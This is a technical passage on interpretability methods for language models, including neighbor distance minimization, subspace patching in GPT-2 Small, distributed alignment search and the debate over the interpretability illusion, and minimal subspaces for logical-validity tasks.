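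Ordered shapes can also appear when the data contain no such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one US city to another, showing it each pair of cities only once. Linear probes could recover a map from the network's activations, including the coordinates of cities not used to train the probes (R² = 0.98). The map exists because the network uses it to calculate directions. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when the researchers removed everything except the coordinates, but fell to 22% when they removed just the coordinates.

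An analyst who finds an ordered shape can check whether neighboring values tend to occur together in text. If they don't, the model probably uses the values in a calculation.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, the points between two days may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B places "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday and "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and found little support for it.

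Clock times moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a time-of-day direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by 1.1 to 1.8 hours.

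When a sentence was uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved toward the center of the weekday circle but stayed in line with one of the days rather than falling between two. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous concepts such as colors or temperatures.

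The result also affects whether the weekday feature counts as irreducible. Seven separate points on a circle are strictly a mixture, and therefore reducible, because a line through any two of them contains 29% of the points. Without the continuous ring, the feature is a set of mutually exclusive values that lie in the same plane and have an order.

Huang and Hahn look for sets of mutually exclusive values, which need not be ordered. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that features that tend to exclude each other end up in the same subspace when space is limited. Huang and Hahn liken their groups to irreducible features, but a group of mutually exclusive directions is a mixture under the definition of Engels and colleagues. So Engels and colleagues are looking for features that cannot be broken down into one-dimensional ones, whereas Huang and Hahn are looking for sets of alternatives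 that vary independently of other sets.

### Neighbor distance minimization

NDM divides the residual stream at one point in the model into subspaces. It produces an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the activations, and a list of subspace sizes. If the list begins with 128 and 96, the first 128 rotated coordinates form one subspace and the next 96 form another. Together, the subspaces cover every dimension.

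The earlier example of rock, paper and scissors with a coin toss shows how neighbor distances can reveal the right blocks. The triangle of throws lies in the xy-plane, with one throw along the y-axis, and heads and tails lie along the z-axis. Every activation is the sum of one throw and one side of the coin. If an analyst separates the xy-plane from the z-axis, the points in the plane fall on three lines, so each point has a close neighbor. If the analyst instead groups x with z and leaves y alone, most of the points in the xz-plane spread over an area, so their neighbors are farther away.

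For 10,000 activations with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance to the nearest neighbor, added over both blocks, is about 0.00025 for the correct division and about 0.008 for the other one.

NDM searches for the rotation that makes these distances small:

minimize (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖yₙₛ − y*ₙₛ‖ over R, with RᵀR = I.

Here yₙₛ is the part of rotated activation n that falls in block s, and y*ₙₛ is its nearest neighbor among the parts of the other activations in that block. The method searches each block separately, so an activation can have a different neighbor in every block. Without the condition on R, the method could reduce every distance by shrinking the activations.

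Huang and Hahn also give a reading of this objective in terms of information. The total correlation of the blocks is

C = Σₛ H(Xₛ) − H(X₁, …, X_S),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. C is zero when the blocks are independent. Rotating the space does not change the last term, so C falls whenever the blocks' separate entropies fall in total. Points with close neighbors have low entropy, so reducing the distances should make the blocks more independent. The match is only approximate, because entropy depends on the logarithms of the distances. Huang and Hahn tried minimizing the logarithms instead, but it did not help.

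This aim also gives NDM an advantage over PCA when two independent features have equal variance. Mutual information still distinguishes the right rotation unless both features are normally distributed, which sparse features are not.

For GPT-2 Small, the full procedure with the best settings was as follows:

1. Collect activations from a text corpus. Start without any rotation and cut the 768 coordinates into 24 blocks of 32.
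2. For each of 128 activations, find the nearest neighbor in every block among about 410,000 others.
3. Adjust R slightly to reduce the distances, and repeat with new activations.
4. After at least 20,000 steps, estimate the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions.
5. Merge the pairs with the highest values, provided they exceed 0.04. Each round merges at most one pair for every eight blocks, and no block joins two pairs.
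6. Continue training, check again every 8,000 steps, and stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

If two blocks stay dependent whatever the rotation R, they probably hold parts of the same variable, so the method merges them. Merging leaves R unchanged, but afterward a neighbor must be close in both blocks at once. One layer of GPT-2 Small took about two hours on a single H100 processor, and one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B took about eight.

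### Recovering known groups

Toy models allow a direct check. In the model with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, Huang and Hahn started with six two-dimensional blocks. Each block depended on only one group even before merging, and merging then produced two six-dimensional subspaces. Each group occupies five dimensions, but NDM has to assign the two spare dimensions to subspaces as well.

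The merging step also worked well with four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features. The normalized mutual information was 0.55 and 0.49 for the two pairs of blocks that belonged together, and below 0.03 for all other pairs. Any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have merged the correct pairs.

In larger toy models, with 160 features in 32 dimensions or 400 in 64, the method came close to recovering the true groups but left a few blocks mixed because training got stuck at an imperfect rotation. Huang and Hahn reduced this problem by rerandomizing badly fitting pairs of blocks during training, but this did not help with language models. A mixed subspace in GPT-2 Small may therefore reflect a failure of the search rather than the way the model stores information.

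### Choices that shape the result

Nobody knows the true groups in a language model, so Huang and Hahn compared settings by changing known pieces of information and measuring whether the effect was concentrated in one subspace. Their score is 0 if the effect is spread evenly and close to 1 if it is concentrated, and they consider values above 0.6 good. The table shows the results of changing one setting at a time, with ranges covering four layers.

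| Setting | Number of subspaces | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings | 11–13 | 0.71 |
| Merge threshold 0.02 instead of 0.04 | 9 | 0.66 |
| Merge threshold 0.05 | 12–15 | 0.71 |
| About 16,000 candidate neighbors instead of 410,000 | 12–14 | 0.63 |
| Activations from OpenWebText instead of MiniPile | Not reported | 0.61 |

A lower merge threshold produces fewer, larger subspaces. Since thresholds of 0.04 and 0.05 scored the same, the scores give no reason to prefer an exact number of subspaces. The mutual information in a language model apparently has no gap as clear as the one in the toy model.

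The effect of the corpus is more surprising. MiniPile did better than OpenWebText, although OpenWebText resembles GPT-2's training data and MiniPile does not. Huang and Hahn suspect this is because MiniPile's texts are more diverse. Independence depends on both the model and the text. If nearly all the medical texts in a corpus were long, topic and position would be harder to separate.

The starting block size was the least tested choice. It was 32 for GPT-2 Small, half the width of an attention head, and was not systematically compared with other sizes. Since blocks can merge but not split, no subspace can have fewer than 32 dimensions. A variable with few values, such as positive or negative sentiment, needs far fewer and has to share a block with something else. The weekday circle needs only two or three dimensions, so it would also sit inside a larger subspace.

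### Reading a subspace through its preimages

NDM doesn't label the subspaces it produces, so Huang and Hahn label them using preimages, an idea from *InversionView* (2024). An activation's preimage is the set of inputs that produce nearly the same activation. Later computation that depends only on this activation gives nearly the same result for all of them. The activation may therefore carry any information these inputs share, but it has lost whatever varies freely among them.

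*InversionView* trains a decoder to generate such inputs. Huang and Hahn instead search a fixed collection of 1,178,970 activations per layer, which they obtained by running GPT-2 Small on 2,000 passages from MiniPile and 2,000 prompts from two standard test tasks. They rotated these activations and stored the part in each subspace separately. To read a subspace, they choose a token, retrieve every other token whose part in that subspace has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with the chosen token's, and look for what the retrieved texts share.

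Searching for similar stored activations works better in subspaces than in the whole residual stream. With 4,000 texts, at most 4,000 stored activations come from any one position. Hardly any of these would also match in current token, previous token and topic, so a search in the full space would find few useful matches. A subspace with large activations could also dominate the similarity and hide the information in the others.

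One of their examples is the token "a" in a passage containing "under a different licence". The table shows what four subspaces returned for this token in the residual stream after the fifth layer.

| Subspace | Dimensions | What the retrieved texts share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | The current token is "a" |
| 6 | 64 | The previous token is "under" |
| 7 | 32 | The token is at about position 118 |
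| 8 | 32 | The text is about licences or permission |

Labeling a subspace takes more than one example, so the next step is to change the token. For "under", "a", "different" and "licence", subspace 2 returned the current token. Subspace 6 returned the previous token, or in one case the previous two. Subspace 7 gave positions around 117 and 119 for the neighbors of "a", and around 384 and 565 for tokens elsewhere. Subspace 8 returned texts about software for two nearby tokens, and texts about medical processes or online advertisements for tokens from other passages.

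The similarity cutoff affects which matches an analyst sees. Too few texts reached 0.85 for "licence" in subspace 2, so Huang and Hahn lowered the cutoff to 0.75, and they suspect that this subspace holds more than the current token. In the position subspace, raising the cutoff to 0.99 narrowed the matches to almost the same position. When a search finds little, the subspace may hold a combination of several things, or the collection of texts may be too small.

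Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so preimages found this way cannot show information that a subspace stores only in the strength of its activation.

### The subspaces of two layers

Huang and Hahn read every subspace after the fifth and tenth layers of GPT-2 Small (layers 4 and 9, counting from zero). The table gives each subspace's number, with its dimensions in parentheses.

| Content | After the fifth layer | After the tenth layer |
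|---|---|---|
| The most recent tokens | 0, 1 (128 each); 2, 3 (96 each); 5 (64) | 0 (128); 1, 2 (96 each); 3 (64); 8 (32) |
| Previous token, with almost nothing about the current one | 6 (64) | – |
| Repetition of the current token | 4 (64) | – |
| Output of induction heads | – | 4 (64) |
| Topic or main subject | 8 (32) | 5 (64) |
| Syntactic role of the current token | – | 6 (64) |
| Position | 7 (32) | 7 (32) |
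| No clear label | 9, 10 (32 each) | 9, 10, 11, 12 (32 each) |

NDM learns a separate rotation for each layer, so subspace 4 in one layer has no special connection to subspace 4 in another.

After the fifth layer, two-thirds of the dimensions hold information about the last few tokens. After the tenth, 54% do, and the information tends to cover longer stretches, such as a whole clause. Twice as many dimensions hold information about the topic as after the fifth layer.

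Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. For example, if "the" appears again after "the ant", they can supply "ant" as a likely next word. Huang and Hahn suggest that the repetition signal after the fifth layer may help activate induction heads in later layers. The tenth-layer subspace holds what the heads copied, which can be a noun or the last two digits of a year.

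The syntactic label is the loosest. This subspace seems to encode properties such as whether a token is a subject or begins a clause, but its distinctions need not match any grammatical category people use.

### What a consistent label means

Huang and Hahn find that most subspaces have a consistent meaning, but their content can still change with the input. In the phrase "for a while", subspace 0 of the fifth layer holds the current token at "for" and "a", but the whole phrase at "while". The label "current unit of meaning" would cover all three cases, but "current token" is wrong for the last one.

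Subspace 4 is harder to describe. If the current token is fairly rare and has already appeared in the text, the subspace groups it with other repeated tokens, regardless of which tokens they are. Otherwise, it groups activations by the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that the model may write a repetition signal only for these repeated tokens and otherwise leave the subspace in a default state, or that NDM may have failed to separate two subspaces.

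Other subspaces have nearly the same label but differ in detail. Subspaces 0 and 1 could both be called "local context", but when the current token is "John", subspace 1 returns texts in which the current token is also "John", while subspace 0 returns texts in which it is some first name and other names appear nearby.

A label with conditions is still useful if the analyst states the conditions in advance. For example, "repetition for rare repeated tokens, otherwise the current token" gives a testable prediction of what a new preimage will contain. A label explains nothing if the analyst adjusts it to fit each preimage, because no preimage could then contradict it.

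The evidence for consistency is weaker than that for SAE latents in one respect. Bricken and colleagues used a blind rater, whereas Huang and Hahn read the preimages themselves and did not report how often each label held. Their examples also all come from NDM subspaces, so they do not show how readable a randomly rotated block of the same size would be. A blind comparison of the two would not be difficult.

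### What SAE latents offer for the same purpose

An SAE can split the same information across several latents. One latent might respond when the previous token is "John" and another when it is "Mary", and the analyst has to work out that both encode the previous token. With NDM, reading a few preimages can be enough to suggest what the whole subspace encodes.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs represent concepts whose values form curves or surfaces in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* An SAE could use a few latents that together span the concept's subspace and are active for every value, or it could use different latents for different ranges of values. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE fell between these two strategies, spreading each concept over many partly redundant latents, more than its number of dimensions would require.

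Most of the SAEs, for example, had some latents that were active for calendar years with a particular last digit and others that were active for a particular decade. Someone who read these latents individually would see "years ending in 7" but not the timeline.

Grouping the latents afterward is possible but unreliable. Engels and colleagues grouped them by the cosine similarity of their output directions and found the weekday circle. Bhalla and colleagues explain that this method can fail because latents that span a subspace efficiently may be nearly perpendicular, and latents for different parts of a curve can point in different directions. In a test with colors, days and temperatures, cosine similarity did not recover the groups. Measures of which latents are active together did better, although the test used only three latents for each concept.

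One of the better measures comes from a model in physics, the Ising model. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Strong values of either sign suggest that two latents belong to the same concept. Besides known concepts, this method found a group of latents for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

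Huang and Hahn also built subspaces from SAE latents, using an adapted version of the cosine method. The best result scored 0.56 on their measure of concentration, against 0.71 for NDM. Grouping latents by joint activity might narrow this gap, but they did not include that method in their comparison.

One advantage of NDM over latents is that its rotation loses no information. The parts in the different subspaces always add up to the original activation, whereas an SAE leaves a reconstruction error. Latents are better for narrow concepts because a dictionary can contain thousands of small, overlapping groups, while NDM divided each layer of GPT-2 Small into only 11 to 13 subspaces. The two methods can also be combined. Huang and Hahn expect that an SAE trained inside one subspace, with a single latent active at a time, would list the subspace's main values, much as an analyst does by reading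 its preimages.

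## Checking a subspace's label by intervention

Preimages show what information a subspace could supply to later layers, but not whether those layers use it. If a subspace holds the previous token, changing its contents should make the model behave as if the previous token were different, and changing the other subspaces should not.

### Patching one subspace

Subspace patching needs two inputs that differ in one piece of information. Huang and Hahn call them the clean and the corrupted input. The procedure is as follows:

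1. Run the model on the clean input and record the output.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and save the residual stream h′ at the chosen layer and token.
3. Run it on the clean input again up to that layer, where the stream is h, and rotate both vectors to get Rh and Rh′.
4. Replace the coordinates of subspace s in Rh with those in Rh′, and rotate back with Rᵀ.
5. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with the one from step 1.

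If Rₛ contains only the rows of R that belong to subspace s, steps 3 and 4 amount to

h̄ = h + RₛᵀRₛ(h′ − h).

For a single direction v, the intervention gives h̄ = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v. It leaves the component of h orthogonal to the subspace unchanged.

### Five tests in GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn's concentration scores come from two tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had traced in GPT-2 Small. In indirect object identification, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by detecting the repeated name and copying the other one. In the second task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32.

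| Test | Where the patch is made | Information changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the fifth layer, at the tokens following the two names | The previous token |
| 2 | After the seventh layer, at the second "John" | Whether "John" came first or second |
| 3 | After the ninth layer, at the last token | Whether "John" came first or second |
| 4 | After the ninth layer, at the last token | Which name is repeated |
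| 5 | After the tenth layer, at the last token | The last two digits of the starting year |

In the first three tests, the corrupted input reverses the order of the two names in the opening clause. In the fourth, it swaps the names throughout, and in the fifth, its starting year ends in 01. Each patch comes after the attention heads that collect the information and before the components that use it. A patch made too early could fail even in the right subspace, because later heads would write the original information again.

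For each subspace, Huang and Hahn averaged the effect over 1,000 examples. In the name tests, the effect is the fall in the correct name's score relative to the repeated name's. In the year test, it is the fall in the total probability of valid years.

If the model keeps a variable in one subspace, patching that subspace should have a large effect and patching the others almost none. Huang and Hahn measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For S subspaces with effects Δ₁ to Δ_S, it is

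G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

With four subspaces, effects of 10, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.75, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.25, and equal effects give 0. The maximum for S subspaces is (S − 1)/S, or about 0.91 for 11 subspaces.

One huge subspace alongside many tiny ones would score well on the raw coefficient because the huge one contains almost everything. Huang and Hahn therefore also calculated a second version, with each effect divided by the subspace's number of dimensions. PCA could score well on that version by packing most of the variance into a few dimensions, so they calculated a third, with each effect divided by the subspace's variance. The table gives the average of the three versions for each test.

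| Method | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Clustered SAE latents | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| PCA, most variance in the smallest subspaces | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| PCA, most variance in the largest subspaces | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Unrotated coordinates | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
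| Random rotation | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn chose 0.6 as the threshold for a good coefficient by looking at a few examples. In the year test, where the coefficient was 0.72, intervening on one NDM subspace lowered the probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points, while the subspace with the next largest effect lowered it by 5.4. When the coefficient was around 0.5, the effect was spread across several subspaces, and below 0.3 no subspace had a clearly larger effect than the rest.

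The first test also supports a label that Huang and Hahn based on the preimages. The subspace they had labeled "previous token" lowered the score difference by 3.60, while the next most effective one lowered it by only 0.03. In the year test, the subspace they had labeled as the output of induction heads had the largest effect.

NDM did less well at the ninth layer. The clustered SAE latents scored higher there on both tests before any division by size or variance, with 0.73 against NDM's 0.63 for the name's position and 0.74 against 0.50 for the name itself. Huang and Hahn could not confidently label the subspace with the largest effect in the position test.

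NDM's overall score of 0.71 is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 24 combinations of settings compared on the same five tests. The others scored between 0.52 and 0.71, all higher than PCA. The SAE score is also the best of several, so comparing them is reasonably fair, but both would probably score lower on new tests.

Blocks of unrotated coordinates did no better than a random rotation, so the slight advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for individual coordinates does not carry over to blocks here. But this baseline groups the coordinates in the order the model stores them, and a better grouping might score higher.

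### Recalled knowledge and knowledge from the prompt

Huang and Hahn had no equally detailed circuits for the larger models they studied, so they created a conflict between two sources of knowledge. A prompt includes the statement "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature" and ends with the unfinished sentence "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training.

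They corrupted each prompt in two ways. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name prevents the model from recalling his field, but it can still copy the field given in the false statement. If only the first mention is replaced, the false statement is no longer about Planck, and the model can still recall his field. They then patched one subspace at a time, at every token position, using 552 prize winners for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 719 for Gemma-2-2B.

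Without patching, Qwen gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace of the twelfth layer with activations from the first kind of corruption raised this to 100%. Patching the same subspace with activations from the second kind did not change how often Qwen gave the recalled answer. That subspace therefore affects recall but not copying. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern. Gemma also had subspaces with a strong effect under one corruption and a negligible effect under the other.

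Huang and Hahn claim only that these subspaces mediate the two mechanisms, not that they contain the two kinds of knowledge. A subspace might instead hold the person's name, which the model needs to look up the prize, or a signal that the name has already appeared. They also expect the separation to depend on the layer. In early layers both mechanisms may need the current token, and in late layers the model may already have resolved the conflict. They chose the layers in preliminary experiments and kept the best of several NDM settings, so the result shows that such subspaces exist at some layers but not how common they are.

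In the Qwen baseline, the unrotated coordinates already formed many nearly independent blocks, which Huang and Hahn describe as "quite special". But the effects of patching these blocks under the two kinds of corruption were positively correlated, so low mutual information between blocks is not enough to separate the two mechanisms.

### Fitting a subspace to a hypothesis

NDM looks for subspaces before anyone has said what they should contain. Distributed alignment search (DAS) works in the opposite order, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". A researcher first writes a small causal model of the task, with variables such as "the repeated name came first". DAS then uses gradient descent to find a subspace for a variable such that patching the subspace changes the output as the causal model predicts. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy,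 is the share of patches that give the predicted answer.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method and found perfect alignments for two binary variables, one for whether two things are equal and one for whether one word entails another. The entailment variable's subspace split further into representations of the individual words, so a perfect score doesn't show that a variable is the smallest meaningful unit. The original method needs the researcher to choose the subspace's size, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size along with the rotation.

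DAS can also locate where a variable first appears. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked for a single direction that carries the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 Small. Accuracy was about 11% in the residual stream entering the ninth layer, 48% in that layer's attention output and 70% in the stream leaving it. These results agree with the known circuit, in which attention heads supply the information.

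### The patching illusion

A subspace can pass such a test without being part of the computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use two axes to explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose one input gives the activation (1, 0) and another gives (−1, 0). The first axis is disconnected, meaning that it distinguishes the inputs but no later layer uses it. The second is dormant, meaning that later layers would respond to it but it is zero for both inputs. Replacing the whole activation (1, 0) with (−1, 0) therefore has no effect on the output.

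Now patch only along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The dot product with v is 1/√2 for the first input and −1/√2 for the second, so the patched activation is

(1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1).

The patch sets the second axis to −1, a value that neither input produces. The output changes for the right pairs of inputs because the first axis supplies the difference between them. An analyst who sees only the output could conclude that the model stores the variable along v.

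Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to find a direction for the repeated name's position, once in the MLP neurons of the ninth layer and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the repeated one. A reduction of 100% means the lead is gone on average, and a larger reduction means the repeated name is ahead on average.

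| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 residual coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on what the MLP writes. Without its disconnected part, the DAS direction in the MLP lost most of its effect, while the one in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. For the residual stream, "disconnected" is only an approximation, meaning that the direction does not affect the attention patterns of three heads known to matter for the task.

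Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion because every signal from earlier layers at a token has to pass through it. An MLP is a side branch, so information can bypass it and still show up in its neurons without being used there.

### The argument over the word "illusion"

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reply that such directions are a real property of distributed representations and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They also use a toy network from the original paper to argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. For input x, the network's hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Patching h₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5, as it should. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the supposedly illusory direction, also gives 5, because the activation becomes (3, 2, 1).

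When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the h₃ direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2) remained, and patching with this vector gave 1.8. By this test, h₃, the correct direction, had lost 80% of its effect and would count as an illusion. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling this shorter vector restores the output to 5. The same happens with the illusory direction, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that points the same way as the one left from h₃. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

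The GPT-2 result has more support. Patching the whole MLP had almost no effect, and this comparison doesn't require removing anything. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Because a random MLP has not learned any copies of the variable, this is evidence against the objection that the original MLP holds two copies whose effects cancel out.

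Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 70% for the residual stream. They treat 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a task, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the correct name's lead, even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer. Both groups reject the MLP direction as a variable the model uses, but they disagree about whether it would have fooled an analyst. That depends on whether the analyst counts changed answers or measures changes in scores.

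In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also object, reasonably, that such a direction may only have learned to return the other fact's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences had different names, objects and templates from the training sentences.

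### When a part has more effect than the whole

Even in the residual stream, the DAS direction had a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7% against 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this is possible. For small changes, changing the activation from h to h′ changes the output by approximately w·(h′ − h), where w is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If the activation is split into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the two-axis example, patching along v sets the second axis to −1 and patching along the other diagonal sets it to 1, so the two effects cancel.

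Some training objectives encourage directions whose effect exceeds that of replacing the whole state. DAS usually trains on cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer. In the last residual state of Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a movie-review task, this produced a direction with three times the effect of replacing the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole-state effect instead, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across 14 models. They recommend always reporting the effect of a whole-state patch at the same place. Without the −8% for the whole MLP, the 46.7% that Makelov and colleagues reported for their MLP direction would wrongly look like a discovery.

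A high score can also come from the wrong mechanism. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes patches that push activations into unusual but harmless regions from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways the model does not use on natural inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters to test how easily DAS exploits them. Each planted unit had a threshold slightly above the highest input it received on any test prompt, so it stayed inactive unless a patch raised its input. They could then switch these units off to see which successful patches had depended on them.

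In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from planted pathways. These figures are for the three types of pathway that drive individual units outside their normal range. All these patches were in the residual stream, so patching there can still produce false successes. On this task, the patched activation's distance to the nearest natural activation didn't help identify them. Its AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46, which means the false successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

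Experiments with planted pathways show what DAS can exploit, but they don't measure how often such pathways occur in real models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on units outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information, the share was about 30% for subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. Their check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual.

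### How well NDM avoids the illusion

Huang and Hahn defend their patching results with three arguments. First, NDM selects subspaces for independence, whereas DAS selects them for their effect on the output. In the two-axis example, the coordinates along the two diagonals are always equal up to sign, so they are not independent, and NDM would keep the original axes instead. Changing one of two independent subspaces should also produce a combination of values that could occur naturally.

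This is the best of the three arguments, but it applies fully only to independent subspaces. NDM allows some mutual information between subspaces, and it measures independence on general text. Two subspaces can be nearly independent on such text and still be closely linked in sentences about Mary and John. Huang and Hahn also chose their settings by the patching scores, but choosing among only 24 combinations leaves far less room to exploit dormant directions than training on the effect itself.

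Their second argument is that they patch the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. This doesn't rule the problem out, because Liu and Chen's false successes also came from patches there. Their third argument is that they also read the subspaces. This is good evidence for the "previous token" subspace, where the label and the patching effect agree, but it can't help with subspaces that have no label.

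A patch that replaces the whole residual stream would be easy to add to the five tests. In the year test, the effects of the 13 subspaces add up to 45 percentage points. If the whole-stream patch had a much smaller effect, some of the subspaces would be counteracting each other.

### Fitting a subspace to a task

DAS needs a hypothesis about the variables in a task. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, ask only how small a subspace can be while still supporting the task. Their minimal viable subspace method keeps the part of the residual stream in a subspace and replaces everything else with its average:

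h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation on unrelated text, and the k columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. The method applies this formula at every token position in one layer and trains U to keep the model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the original. It then repeats the training for different values of k. This objective is lowest when the output matches the intact model's, whereas cross-entropy can fall further when the effect is exaggerated.

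The task was to judge whether short arguments are logically valid, answering 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. Two dimensions out of 4,096 were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one out of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over the two models, accuracy stayed at 0.99 when Kean and Boix-Adsera kept only the subspace and fell to 0.51, about chance, when they removed it. The results were similar for arguments with made-up words and for phrasings not used in the search.

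By contrast, removing the subspace left factual knowledge, memory for words and multiplication almost intact, while keeping only the subspace reduced them to chance or below. Performance on a test of multi-step deduction, however, fell under both interventions. If the subspace contained a general mechanism for logic, keeping it should have preserved at least some of that ability.

A simpler explanation is that the subspace stores the verdict, "valid" or "invalid", for which one dimension is enough. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that simple classifiers can read an argument's validity from the activations around these layers with near-perfect accuracy. The model could have done the reasoning in earlier layers, where the method needed larger subspaces. In Qwen's two-dimensional subspace, a straight line separates valid arguments from invalid ones. Gemma's activations also cluster by argument type,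 which suggests that its subspace stores more than the verdict.

In the last layer tested, the subspace had a more trivial role: it controlled the choice of answer symbol. Removing it from Qwen at that layer reduced accuracy on factual questions to zero when the answers were "1" and "2" but had no effect when they were "A" and "B". When it was removed at layer 22, Qwen could still answer factual questions with answers "1" and "2".

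The dimensions found are upper limits, because the search can miss smaller solutions. In Qwen3-8B, the search often got stuck, apparently because a few coordinates had extreme values. One of them carried 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onward. Fixing two such coordinates in advance solved the problem at layer 6.

Kean and Boix-Adsera call their method unsupervised because it needs no correct answers or predefined variables. But it needs prompts for a chosen task, so it can't divide up a whole residual stream as NDM does, and it doesn't label the subspaces it finds. They suggest comparing its subspaces with DAS subspaces for known logical variables, which could show whether the two dimensions in Qwen carry anything besides the verdict.

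## Why some subspaces resist interpretation

Researchers can use interventions to check a subspace's label, but some subspaces have no clear label to check. Of the 24 subspaces that Huang and Hahn examined in GPT-2 Small, six have no clear label, two after the fifth layer and four after the tenth. Such a subspace may contain only noise, or it may carry a real signal that people can't recognize from example texts. The method may also have divided the space or displayed the subspace's contents badly.

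### The unlabeled subspaces in GPT-2 Small

The clearest pattern is in subspace 9 after the fifth layer, where nearly all activations point in almost the same direction and so differ mainly in length. In Huang and Hahn's examples, the length is usually between 10 and 50. It is almost always small when the current token is in the middle of a word the tokenizer has split, and it is about 2,000 for the end-of-text token, which separates documents. Huang and Hahn found no single property that accounts for these lengths. Subspace 10 shows the same pattern less consistently.

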